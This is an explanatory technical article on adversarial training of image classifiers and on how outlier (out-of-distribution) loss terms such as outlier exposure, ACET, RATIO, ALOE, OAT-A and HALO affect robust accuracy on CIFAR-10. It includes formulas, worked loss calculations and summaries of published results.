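# How out-of-distribution training terms affect adversarially robust accuracy

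## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the picture, often too slight for a person to notice, can make an accurate classifier give a confident wrong answer. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which an attack algorithm alters every training image to mislead the current model, and the model learns from the altered images. Some methods also train on images that belong to none of the classes, and penalise the model when it favours one class for them. Researchers first used this penalty to help models flag unfamiliar inputs. A separate question is whether it also raises or lowers accuracy on the ordinary classes under attack.

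*Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2021) essentially compares two networks trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The first network is trained on CIFAR-10 alone. For the second, half of every training batch consists of unrelated photographs from the web, each with a target of probability 0.1 for every class. Both networks are tested only on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and the measure is the share they still classify correctly.

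The ten-class photographs are the in-distribution data. The web photographs are out-of-distribution (OOD) data, or outliers, and an outlier term is any loss on them that is added to the main classification loss. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the overlap between the two fields, distinguishes a semantic shift, which brings in new classes, from a covariate shift, which changes the appearance of familiar ones. Outliers are a semantic shift, while an attacked picture of a truck is a covariate shift because it still shows a truck. The engineer therefore trains on a semantic shift and measures the effect on robustness to a covariate shift, and it is not obvious that there should be an effect.

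### Attacks and the two accuracies

A threat model states which changes an attacker may make. For an image $x$ it is usually the set of all points within a fixed distance of $x$:

$$T(x) = \{z : \|z - x\|_p \le \epsilon\}.$$

The perturbation radius $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, and the norm $p$ defines how to measure it. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean distance, so an attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). On a scale from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets the attacker change every value by that amount. An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by only about 2.3/255. Accuracies under these two threat models are therefore not comparable, even for the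 same network.

An adversarial example is a point in $T(x)$ that the classifier gets wrong although its true class has not changed. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) defines an unchanged class as one that an ideal observer would still unambiguously assign to the altered image. This condition rules out very large radii, at which an attack can add real features of another class to the image.

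Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified in-distribution test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when each image is replaced by the worst point in its allowed set. Because that set always includes the unmodified image, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Real attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since they may miss the worst point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the same CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% against a 7-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step version of it.

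### Adversarial training and TRADES

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss, normally cross-entropy. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network in the ordinary way on the attacked images.

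No exact method solves the inner problem for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{T(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

The attacker uses only the sign of the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The attacker moves every value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss, then applies the projection $\Pi$, which moves any value outside the allowed set back to its edge. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the 0–255 scale and the radius is 8. The attack starts from a random point in the set, say 103. With a step size of 2 and a gradient that stays positive, the value goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. Mądry and colleagues trained on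 CIFAR-10 with seven such steps. A number after the name, as in PGD-20, is the number of steps. Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, which makes adversarial training slow. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) report in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that it is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

That paper also introduced TRADES, the main alternative to the objective above. It starts from an identity. An image counts against robust accuracy either because the classifier gets it wrong to begin with (natural error) or because the classifier gets it right but a decision boundary lies within the attacker's reach (boundary error), and the robust error is the sum of the two. TRADES gives each part its own loss. In the form that Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, use for their work on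 detection, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big) \Big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities, CE is cross-entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The cross-entropy term rewards correct answers on clean images. The KL term penalises the largest shift in the prediction that an attack can cause, whether or not the prediction was right. It never uses the label $y$, so one can compute it on unlabelled images as well.

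The weight $\beta$ (written $1/\lambda$ in the original paper) sets how much that stability counts relative to clean accuracy. At zero, TRADES is ordinary training. At the other extreme the cheapest solution is a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, which no attack can move and which is useless. Zhang and colleagues measured the range in between with a small residual network on CIFAR-10, under PGD-20 at radius 0.031:

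| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Such pairs of clean and robust accuracy trace a trade-off curve as $\beta$ varies. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 increases robust accuracy by 3.5 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points, without extra data. An outlier term that produces the same changes has only moved the model along this curve. It counts as an improvement only if it reaches a pair that no setting of $\beta$ reaches without it.

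### What robustness costs

The loss of clean accuracy is large and occurs across methods. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The loss also grows with the radius. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.6% with training against an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255, to 86.5% at 4/255 and to 79.6% at 8/255.

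Their explanation uses a toy problem with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One feature, called robust, agrees with the label 95% of the time, and a small perturbation cannot flip it. A large number $d$ of other features, called non-robust, each follow a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is tiny. One non-robust feature alone barely helps predict the label, but the average of all $d$ has variance $1/d$. Once $\eta$ is at least $3/\sqrt{d}$, the sign of that average is right more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on it. An attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta$ turns each mean from $\eta y$ into $-\eta y$, which makes the sign of the average wrong more than 99% of the time. Adversarial training drives the weight on the non-robust features to zero, which leaves a classifier with 95% accuracy both clean and under attack. Tsipras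 and colleagues prove that in this problem a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, however much data it learns from.

It is less settled whether photographs behave like the toy problem. The same paper finds that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when there are very few training images, most visibly on handwritten digits. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) summarises the dispute and cites an opposing argument that a classifier could be both accurate and robust if its output changes only gradually around each input. Researchers continue to propose methods to reduce the trade-off, such as *Robust Alignment* (2026). But adversarial training still nearly always lowers the clean accuracy of networks used in practice.

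Robustness also takes more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form overlapping Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, with the overlap set so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. To get the same error under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of constant radius, the number of examples has to grow roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, and no learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. For a CIFAR image $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, though the theorem doesn't specify its constants and photographs don't follow the Gaussian model. Their experiment on CIFAR-10 gives more direct evidence. The network classified attacked training images almost perfectly but got only 47% of attacked test images right, a gap of about 50 points, while its accuracy on clean test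 images was about 87%.

This gap widens as training goes on. Training for longer rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning, but *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that it can hurt in adversarial training. Past a certain point, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while robust accuracy on test images gets worse, which the paper named robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and ended at 48.6%. The drop was 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ radius of 128/255, so its size depends on the dataset and the norm. Robust overfitting also occurs when training with TRADES.

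The simplest cure is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the published TRADES result. Rice and colleagues also tried several forms of regularisation and data augmentation, but none did clearly better than early stopping except adding unlabelled images. This gave a more robust model at some checkpoints, although results varied widely between epochs.

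So there is good reason to want more images. The natural choice is more pictures of the same classes, each with a pseudo-label, which is a class label assigned by another model. Lee and colleagues note that suitable pictures of chosen classes are hard to collect and that the benefit depends on how accurate the pseudo-labels are. Outliers avoid both problems, since almost any picture will do and every one gets the same uniform label, $1/K$ for each of $K$ classes. But the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues concerns the number of examples from the distribution that the classifier has to learn, so it doesn't guarantee that pictures of other things can replace them.

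### Outlier exposure and the detection score

The uniform label has a different origin, in work on detecting inputs unlike the training data. Classifiers tend to give confident answers on such inputs, and *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduced outlier exposure to flag them. The method fine-tunes a classifier on its usual task while an added loss pushes its predictions towards uniform on a large set of unperturbed outliers. At test time, a low top probability marks an input as suspect. The training outliers come from a different source than the test outliers, so the method has to generalise to new kinds of outlier. It is still used for detection, for example in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares detectors for plant disease images.

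The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random outlier as more anomalous than a random in-distribution input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. For CIFAR-10, outlier exposure raised average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight on the outlier loss so that it would barely affect classification accuracy, but their design did not account for accuracy under attack.

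A better AUROC does not imply better robust accuracy. Augustin and colleagues trained several CIFAR-10 networks. The ordinary network had an average AUROC of 94.2%. The one trained with outlier exposure but no adversarial training reached 96.5%, yet its robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 was 0.0%. An adversarially trained network had a lower AUROC, 88.9%, but kept 70.4% robust accuracy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes but cut accuracy by over 10% on covariate-shifted images of the CIFAR-10 classes. Those shifts were not attacks, so the result is only indirect evidence about robust accuracy.

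An attacker can target the detector instead of the classifier, making an outlier look familiar or a familiar image look strange. Karunanayake and colleagues call resistance to these attacks robust OOD detection. It is separate from robust accuracy, and a paper that reports a high AUROC "under attack" may be referring only to robust OOD detection.

### The datasets

Most of the experiments draw on five image collections:

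- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, 32 × 32 pixels in colour, in ten classes such as automobiles and trucks.
- CIFAR-100 has the same size and format with 100 classes, none of them shared with CIFAR-10, though some come close (its "pickup truck", for instance).
- SVHN consists of 32 × 32 colour photographs of house numbers, with the ten digits as classes.
- Restricted ImageNet groups part of the large ImageNet collection into broad animal classes such as dog, bird and insect; Tsipras and colleagues give their number as eight in the text and list nine in the table.
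- 80 Million Tiny Images is a huge, varied set of 32 × 32 pictures from the web and the usual source of outliers for the CIFAR sets and SVHN. It contains some CIFAR images, which Hendrycks and colleagues removed before using it.

Studies disagree about how outlier terms affect robust accuracy. Lee et al. and Augustin et al. report gains of several points, *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) found robust accuracy largely unchanged, and Lyons Keenan et al. saw a slight loss as they put more weight on the outlier term. The experiments also differ in threat model, outlier images and baseline, which may partly explain the disagreement.

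## Choosing the outlier loss and attacking the outliers

The name "outlier term" covers several different losses, which may account for some of the disagreement between studies. All of them fit one template:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell_{\text{in}}(x,y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\ell_{\text{out}}(x')\big]$$

Here $x$ is an in-distribution image with label $y$, $x'$ is an outlier and $\lambda$ is the outlier weight. The designer chooses which images to attack during training (none, the outliers, the in-distribution images or both) and which output to reward on an outlier. This output is usually the uniform label, but it can also be an extra "none of these" class.

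### Which images to attack

Plain outlier exposure attacks no images. For classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x'), u)\big],$$

where $u$ is the uniform label and $\mathrm{CE}(f(x'),u) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln f_k(x')$. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. If some classes are much more common than others, one could use the class frequencies in place of the uniform label, but the uniform label worked well enough on their datasets.

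This loss lowers confidence on the outliers themselves, but not necessarily on slightly altered copies of them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proposed adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) to deal with the altered copies. They first proved that networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, become almost certain of some class when one scales up nearly any input far enough. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. ACET perturbs each outlier to make the model as confident as possible, then trains the model to be unsure about the result. Augustin and colleagues write it as

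$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_{\text{out}}} \mathrm{CE}(f(x'+\delta), u)\Big].$$

The original version used synthetic noise as outliers, half of it made by shuffling the pixels of training images, whereas Augustin and colleagues used photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. It also penalised the logarithm of the largest class probability instead of the cross-entropy to the uniform label.

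ACET never attacks the in-distribution images, so it does not train for robust accuracy directly. Some robustness carries over all the same. The ACET network of Augustin and colleagues kept 52.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, where plain outlier exposure left none. One can also attack both sides:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_{\text{in}}} \mathrm{CE}(f(x+\delta), y)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_{\text{out}}} \mathrm{CE}(f(x'+\delta), u)\Big].$$

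Three groups published this objective under different names. Augustin and colleagues call it RATIO and wanted a robust classifier with trustworthy confidence and explanations. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, call it ALOE and wanted a detector that withstands attack. Lee and colleagues call it OAT-A, the adversarial form of "out-of-distribution data augmented training", and their aim was accuracy on the ordinary classes. They describe RATIO as "practically identical" to OAT-A. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, likewise treat ALOE and RATIO as one objective with different norms. The settings on CIFAR-10 differ much more than the formula:

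| | RATIO | ALOE | OAT-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ |
| In-distribution radius | 0.25 or 0.5 | 1/255 | 8/255 |
| Outlier radius | 1.0 | 1/255 | 8/255 |
| Outlier weight λ | 1 (equal mix) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Batch (in-distribution + outliers) | 128 + 128 | 64 + 128 | 64 + 64 |

Any conflict between results for these methods must therefore come from the settings, the data or the training recipe. ALOE's radius of 1/255 is especially small. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that earlier work chose such small radii to protect clean accuracy, although images still look unchanged at 8/255. Experiments at 1/255 are weak evidence about robustness at 8/255.

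The remaining combination, which Chen and colleagues call AOE, attacks the in-distribution images and leaves the outliers clean. They compared it with ALOE, which differs only in also attacking the outliers. On CIFAR-10, attacking the outliers raised AUROC under a detection attack from 78.4% to 91.3%, while AUROC on clean images barely changed (97.8% against 98.3%). These are detection scores, so they don't show how attacking the outliers affects robust accuracy.

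Robustness to attacks on in-distribution points does not necessarily carry over to attacks on outliers, or the reverse. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained small networks on points in a plane, with two classes and two regions of outliers. Attacking only the in-distribution points produced a robust classifier, but perturbed outliers still escaped detection. Attacking only the outliers fixed that problem but left the in-distribution points vulnerable. Attacking both solved both problems, though the regions were far enough apart for a perfect solution to exist. In a similar toy problem, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that attacking only the outliers moved the detector's boundary closer to the in-distribution points on the side where the outliers lay, which reduced the safety margin there. That boundary separates in-distribution points from outliers, not one class from another, so neither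 toy problem establishes what happens to robust accuracy.

### The uniform label in numbers

With ten classes, the cross-entropy to the uniform label has a minimum of $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$, reached when every class has probability 0.1. An outlier loss of 2.33 in a training log therefore means that the model fits the uniform label almost perfectly. Some papers instead use a KL divergence, which is 0 at the same point. With $K$ classes, $\mathrm{KL}(f(x'),u)$ equals $\ln K$ minus the entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread.

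Suppose the model gives one class a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine 0.01. The two losses are

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\tfrac{1}{10}(\ln 0.91 + 9\ln 0.01) \approx 4.154, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = 0.91\ln 9.1 + 9 \times 0.01\ln 0.1 \approx 1.802.$$

The same calculation for other predictions gives:

| Top class | Each other class | Cross-entropy to uniform | KL(f, u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0 |
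| 0.19 | 0.09 | 2.333 | 0.037 |
| 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.154 | 1.802 |
| 0.9991 | 0.0001 | 8.289 | 2.293 |

The constant 2.303 has no gradient, so it doesn't affect training. The last row shows a difference that does. The cross-entropy grows without limit as the small probabilities approach zero, but this KL divergence cannot exceed 2.303, so it is almost flat for a very confident prediction.

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits $z_k$ into probabilities $f_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient of the cross-entropy to the uniform label with respect to $z_k$ is $f_k - 1/K$. For the prediction with 0.91 on one class, that is 0.81 for the top logit and −0.09 for each of the others. Gradient descent therefore lowers the top logit and raises the rest until all ten are equal. They can be equal at any value, since softmax depends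 only on the differences between logits.

With $\mathrm{KL}(f,u)$, the gradient on the top logit is 0.37 for the same prediction. For the prediction with 0.9991 on one class, it is less than 0.01, compared with 0.90 for the cross-entropy. $\mathrm{KL}(f,u)$ can therefore be slow to correct the outliers that the model gets most wrong. The reverse order, $\mathrm{KL}(u,f)$, equals the cross-entropy minus $\ln K$, so it has the same gradients as the cross-entropy. Anyone who reimplements one of these methods should check which order the code uses, because a value of $\lambda$ tuned for one may not suit the other.

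The original ACET loss is the logarithm of the top probability, and its gradient with respect to the top logit is $1 - f_{\text{top}}$. This gradient is close to zero when the model is very confident and about 0.9 when the prediction is nearly uniform, so the updates don't shrink as the model approaches its target. That may be why Augustin and colleagues found this loss harder to optimise than the cross-entropy.

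The uniform label also lowers confidence on ordinary images that resemble outliers. Suppose half of the images with a certain appearance are clearly labelled in-distribution images and half are outliers. With $\lambda = 1$ and no attacks, the best single prediction for them is the average of the two targets, 0.55 for the correct class and 0.05 for each of the others. The correct class still has the highest probability, but by a smaller margin. Augustin and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ as the ratio of outliers to in-distribution images that the classifier will receive in use.

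Training with outliers can also lower a model's confidence, measured here by the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 validation images, the gap was 25.0 percentage points for RATIO and 2.0 for adversarial training alone, both with an in-distribution radius of 0.5. On SVHN, whose house numbers are easy to tell apart from the web photographs, the gaps were 3.3 and 3.0 points. Dividing all the logits by a suitable constant removed most of the CIFAR-10 gap. This cannot change which class has the highest logit, so low confidence after training with outliers does not by itself mean low accuracy.

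### A stability penalty on outliers

RATIO, ALOE and OAT-A require a uniform prediction at the worst point near each outlier. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, in their detection method HALO, instead split the outlier loss in the manner of TRADES:

$$\ell_{\text{out}}(x') = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'), u\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'), f(x'+\delta)\big).$$

The first term pushes the prediction on the clean outlier toward uniform, and the second is the stability penalty from TRADES. With $\beta = 0$, the loss reduces to outlier exposure with a KL divergence. The stability penalty alone would not make the model unsure, because a prediction that stays at 0.99 for "truck" throughout the allowed set incurs almost no penalty.

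Suppose the model gives a clean outlier 0.19 for one class and 0.09 for each of the others, and an attack raises the top class to 0.91 and lowers each of the others to 0.01. The uniformity term is 0.037, and the stability term is $0.19\ln(0.19/0.91) + 0.81\ln(0.09/0.01) \approx 1.482$. With $\beta = 1$ the total is about 1.52, nearly all of it from the stability term. As the clean prediction approaches uniform, the attack that changes it most becomes an attack that makes the model confident, so the method trains on much the same perturbed images as ALOE.

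The outlier loss comes from applying the TRADES argument to a detector that flags any input whose prediction has high entropy. On outliers, reducing the detector's natural error means raising the entropy, which is the same as lowering $\mathrm{KL}(f(x'),u)$. By the same argument, the robustness term would penalise changes in entropy. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead penalised changes in the whole prediction, because this worked well and let them use the same robustness term on in-distribution data and outliers. The attack should start from a random point near $x'$, because the divergence from $f(x')$ has zero gradient at $x'$ itself.

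### An extra class or a separate detector

A classifier can also have an explicit output for unfamiliar inputs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, add a class numbered $K+1$ and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{CE}(f(x'+\delta), K+1)\Big]$$

with $\lambda = 1$. Like ACET, ATOM attacks only outliers, and Karunanayake and colleagues note that it perturbs just half of them. Before each epoch it also scores a fresh sample of outliers with the current model and favours those that look most familiar. At test time the system rejects an input if the probability of the extra class exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it returns the most probable of the $K$ ordinary classes.

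The extra class constrains the ordinary logits much less than the uniform label does. Suppose an outlier has a logit of 4 for "truck", 0 for the other nine ordinary classes and 10 for the extra class. The extra class gets 99.7% of the probability, so the loss is only about 0.003, even though "truck" has 86% of the remaining probability. With the uniform label, the same ten ordinary logits would give a loss of 3.75, well above the minimum of 2.303, and training would continue to pull them together. ATOM's gradient lowers each ordinary logit in proportion to its probability, without requiring the logits to be equal, and nearly vanishes once the extra class dominates.

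The choice between a uniform label and an extra class for outliers matters for robust accuracy because an attack on a truck image succeeds by changing the differences between the ordinary classes' logits. The uniform label acts on those differences directly, whereas an extra class affects them mainly through the features that all the outputs share. The extra class also complicates measurement, since an attacker might cause the truck to be rejected as an outlier instead of misclassified, and a comparison has to specify whether that counts as an error.

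A detector outside the classifier avoids the interaction. Azizmalayeri and colleagues train a discriminator, a network with a single familiar-or-unfamiliar output, on features from a robust classifier trained beforehand. They attack both familiar and unfamiliar real images during training, but update only the discriminator and a generator of artificial outlier features. The classifier's logits therefore don't change, and neither does its clean or robust accuracy, provided that rejections don't count as errors.

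Hendrycks and colleagues tested an intermediate design, a small confidence branch attached to the classifier. They add $0.5\,\mathbb{E}[\log b(x')]$ to the loss, where $b(x')$ is the branch's confidence in an outlier $x'$. This term contains no class logits, but it can still change them through any trainable layers the branch shares with the classifier.

### One training step of OAT-A

Lee and colleagues train on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. One step goes as follows:

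1. Draw 64 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 64 outliers, and give every outlier the target 0.1 for each class.
2. Attack all 128 images against the current weights. For a picture of a truck, PGD raises the loss on the label "truck". For an outlier, it raises the cross-entropy to the uniform label, which drives the prediction towards whichever class is easiest to reach.
3. Run the perturbed images through the network and compute the mean loss on each half. Multiply the in-distribution loss by 1/2 and the outlier loss by $\lambda/2$, then add them. (Lee and colleagues write $\alpha$ for $\lambda$ and set it to 1.)
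4. Compute the gradient of the sum with respect to the weights and take one step of gradient descent.

If the mean losses are 1.20 on the in-distribution half and 2.40 on the outliers, the total is 1.80. The outlier loss includes a constant 2.303, so training can reduce it by only about 0.10. It is therefore better to log the two losses separately.

The attack does not have to maximise the loss used to train the weights. For in-distribution inputs, Augustin and colleagues maximise the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one, but still update the weights using the cross-entropy. With only seven steps, this attack produced a higher cross-entropy than maximising the cross-entropy directly.

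The added compute depends on the batch size and the number of attack steps. An attack with $T$ steps takes about $T$ forward and backward passes per image, and the weight update takes one more. In OAT-A, outliers replace half of the batch, so a training step takes the same compute as ordinary adversarial training on 128 images but uses only half as many labelled images. Keeping the full labelled batch and adding an equal number of outliers, attacked with the same $T$, doubles the compute.

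RATIO takes more compute because it uses 7 attack steps on each in-distribution image and 20 to 40 on each outlier. Including the training pass, each pair of images needs 8 passes for the in-distribution image and 21 to 41 for the outlier, or roughly 3.6 to 6.1 times the compute of adversarial training without outliers. Clean outliers need only one pass each, so adding an equal number of them to seven-step adversarial training increases compute by about an eighth. These estimates ignore data loading and assume all passes take equally long.

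### Separate radii for the two sides

The in-distribution radius $\epsilon_{\text{in}}$ and the outlier radius $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ need not be equal. ALOE and OAT-A use one value for both, but Augustin and colleagues train RATIO with an outlier radius two or four times the in-distribution radius. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, they use an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25 or 0.5 on in-distribution images and 1.0 on outliers. For Restricted ImageNet, whose images are much larger, they use 1.75 or 3.5 on in-distribution images and 7.0 on outliers.

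Raising $\epsilon_{\text{in}}$ usually lowers clean accuracy. A large radius for outliers harms it less directly, because an outlier has no correct class to preserve. But the uniform label must still be appropriate after the attack. If the attack adds a recognisable cat to a picture of a lawn, training the model to be unsure about the result is a mistake. Augustin and colleagues saw class features begin to appear in attacked CIFAR-10 and SVHN images at an $\ell_2$ radius of about 1.0 and questioned whether robustness beyond that point is desirable. Their outlier radius is therefore near a sensible upper limit.

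The limit on the attack radius depends on the outliers. Hein and colleagues could use an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3, about 77/255, because their perturbed noise images still showed no structure resembling the training classes. The same radius would let an attacker change much of what a photograph shows.

A larger radius also requires a longer attack. Augustin and colleagues used a step size of 0.1 for both in-distribution images and outliers on CIFAR-10. Without momentum, an attack needs ten such steps in a straight line to travel a distance of 1.0, so they started with 20 steps on outliers instead of seven. Hein and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.0075, which add up to 0.3. If the outlier radius grows but the attack stays short, part of the allowed region may never influence training.

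### Why ACET was hard to train

Augustin and colleagues repeatedly failed to train ResNet50, a 50-layer network, with ACET on CIFAR-10. A 20-step attack was often too weak to get close to the worst point near an outlier, and the model gradually became less robust during training. They added five steps whenever the learning rate dropped, up towards 40, but training remained unstable. It repeatedly ended with an average top probability close to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 test images, which means that the model gave all ten classes almost the same probability.

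ACET trained without problems on CIFAR-10 after they switched to the smaller ResNet18 and shortened training from 220 epochs to 100. They made both changes together, so it is unclear which one mattered. On CIFAR-100 they could not train a satisfactory ACET model with either network, despite trying several attack schedules and forms of data augmentation. They attribute part of the difficulty to using photographs as outliers, which are much harder to separate from CIFAR images than the smoothed noise used in the original method.

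RATIO uses the same outlier loss and trained stably on both datasets, even with ResNet50. The main difference is that it also attacks the in-distribution images, which Augustin and colleagues believe stabilises training, though they don't explain why in detail. On Restricted ImageNet, RATIO's clean accuracy dropped unexpectedly at the larger radii, so Augustin and colleagues added a loss on clean in-distribution images. Each batch then contained 128 clean images, 128 attacked images and 128 attacked outliers. They used the same mixture of clean and attacked images for the adversarially trained baseline.

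Two checks that need little compute would catch the failures seen with ACET. Tracking the average top probability on clean in-distribution images reveals a collapse towards $1/K$. Attacking a fixed set of outliers every few epochs, with several times the usual number of steps, shows whether the training attack has become too weak. If the longer attack finds much higher confidence, a low outlier loss during training is not evidence that the model has learned to assign low confidence to outliers.

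## Why an outlier term can raise or lower robust accuracy

An outlier loss is computed on images from outside the classes the classifier is trained to recognize, so it can affect accuracy on attacked images of those classes only through the weights that process both kinds of image. Lee and colleagues give the most detailed account of how this could help. They argue that photographs of very different things contain the same misleading patterns, and that training on outliers reduces the classifier's reliance on them.

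### Robust and non-robust features

A feature is any number a network computes from an image. It is useful if it correlates with the correct class. A robust feature still correlates with the class after the worst perturbation within the radius. A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but an attack can reverse its correlation with the class.

Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that photographs contain non-robust features. As *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recounts, they used PGD to push images towards a target class and then labelled each image with that class. When the targets were random, only the non-robust features matched the new labels. Networks trained on these images could still classify ordinary ones.

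Lee and colleagues also assume that different datasets share these features. They base this on a finding by Naseer and colleagues, who in 2019 trained a perturbation generator on paintings, cartoons or medical images and found that its perturbations also fooled ImageNet classifiers.

### The Gaussian model

The model of Lee and colleagues has two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and describes images by their features instead of their pixels. An in-distribution image has one robust feature and $d$ non-robust ones:

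$$z_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(y, u^2), \qquad z_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1) \quad \text{for } k = 2, \dots, d+1.$$

An outlier has the same features with different means:

$$z_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, v^2), \qquad z_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta q, 1).$$

A picture of a lawn shows neither a cat nor a truck, so its robust feature averages zero. But its texture may resemble the non-robust pattern of one of the two classes. The hidden label $q$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, indicates which class, and the constant $\eta$ is the strength of that pattern.

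The classifier gives class $+1$ the probability $\sigma(w \cdot z)$, where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. Outliers have the target 0.5, the uniform label for two classes. The weights start at $w = (0, 1/d, \dots, 1/d)$, so the classifier initially relies only on non-robust features.

In Theorem 1, the gradient of the outlier loss with respect to feature $z_k$ is $w_k(\sigma(w \cdot z) - \tfrac12)$. The attack moves each feature by a fixed amount $s$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. (Lee and colleagues write $\lambda$ for $s$, but here $\lambda$ is the outlier weight.) The average of many non-robust features almost always has the same sign as $q$, and so does $\sigma(w \cdot z) - \tfrac12$. The attack therefore adds $sq$ to every non-robust feature, raising its mean from $\eta q$ to $(\eta + s)q$. The robust feature does not move because its weight, and therefore its gradient, is zero.

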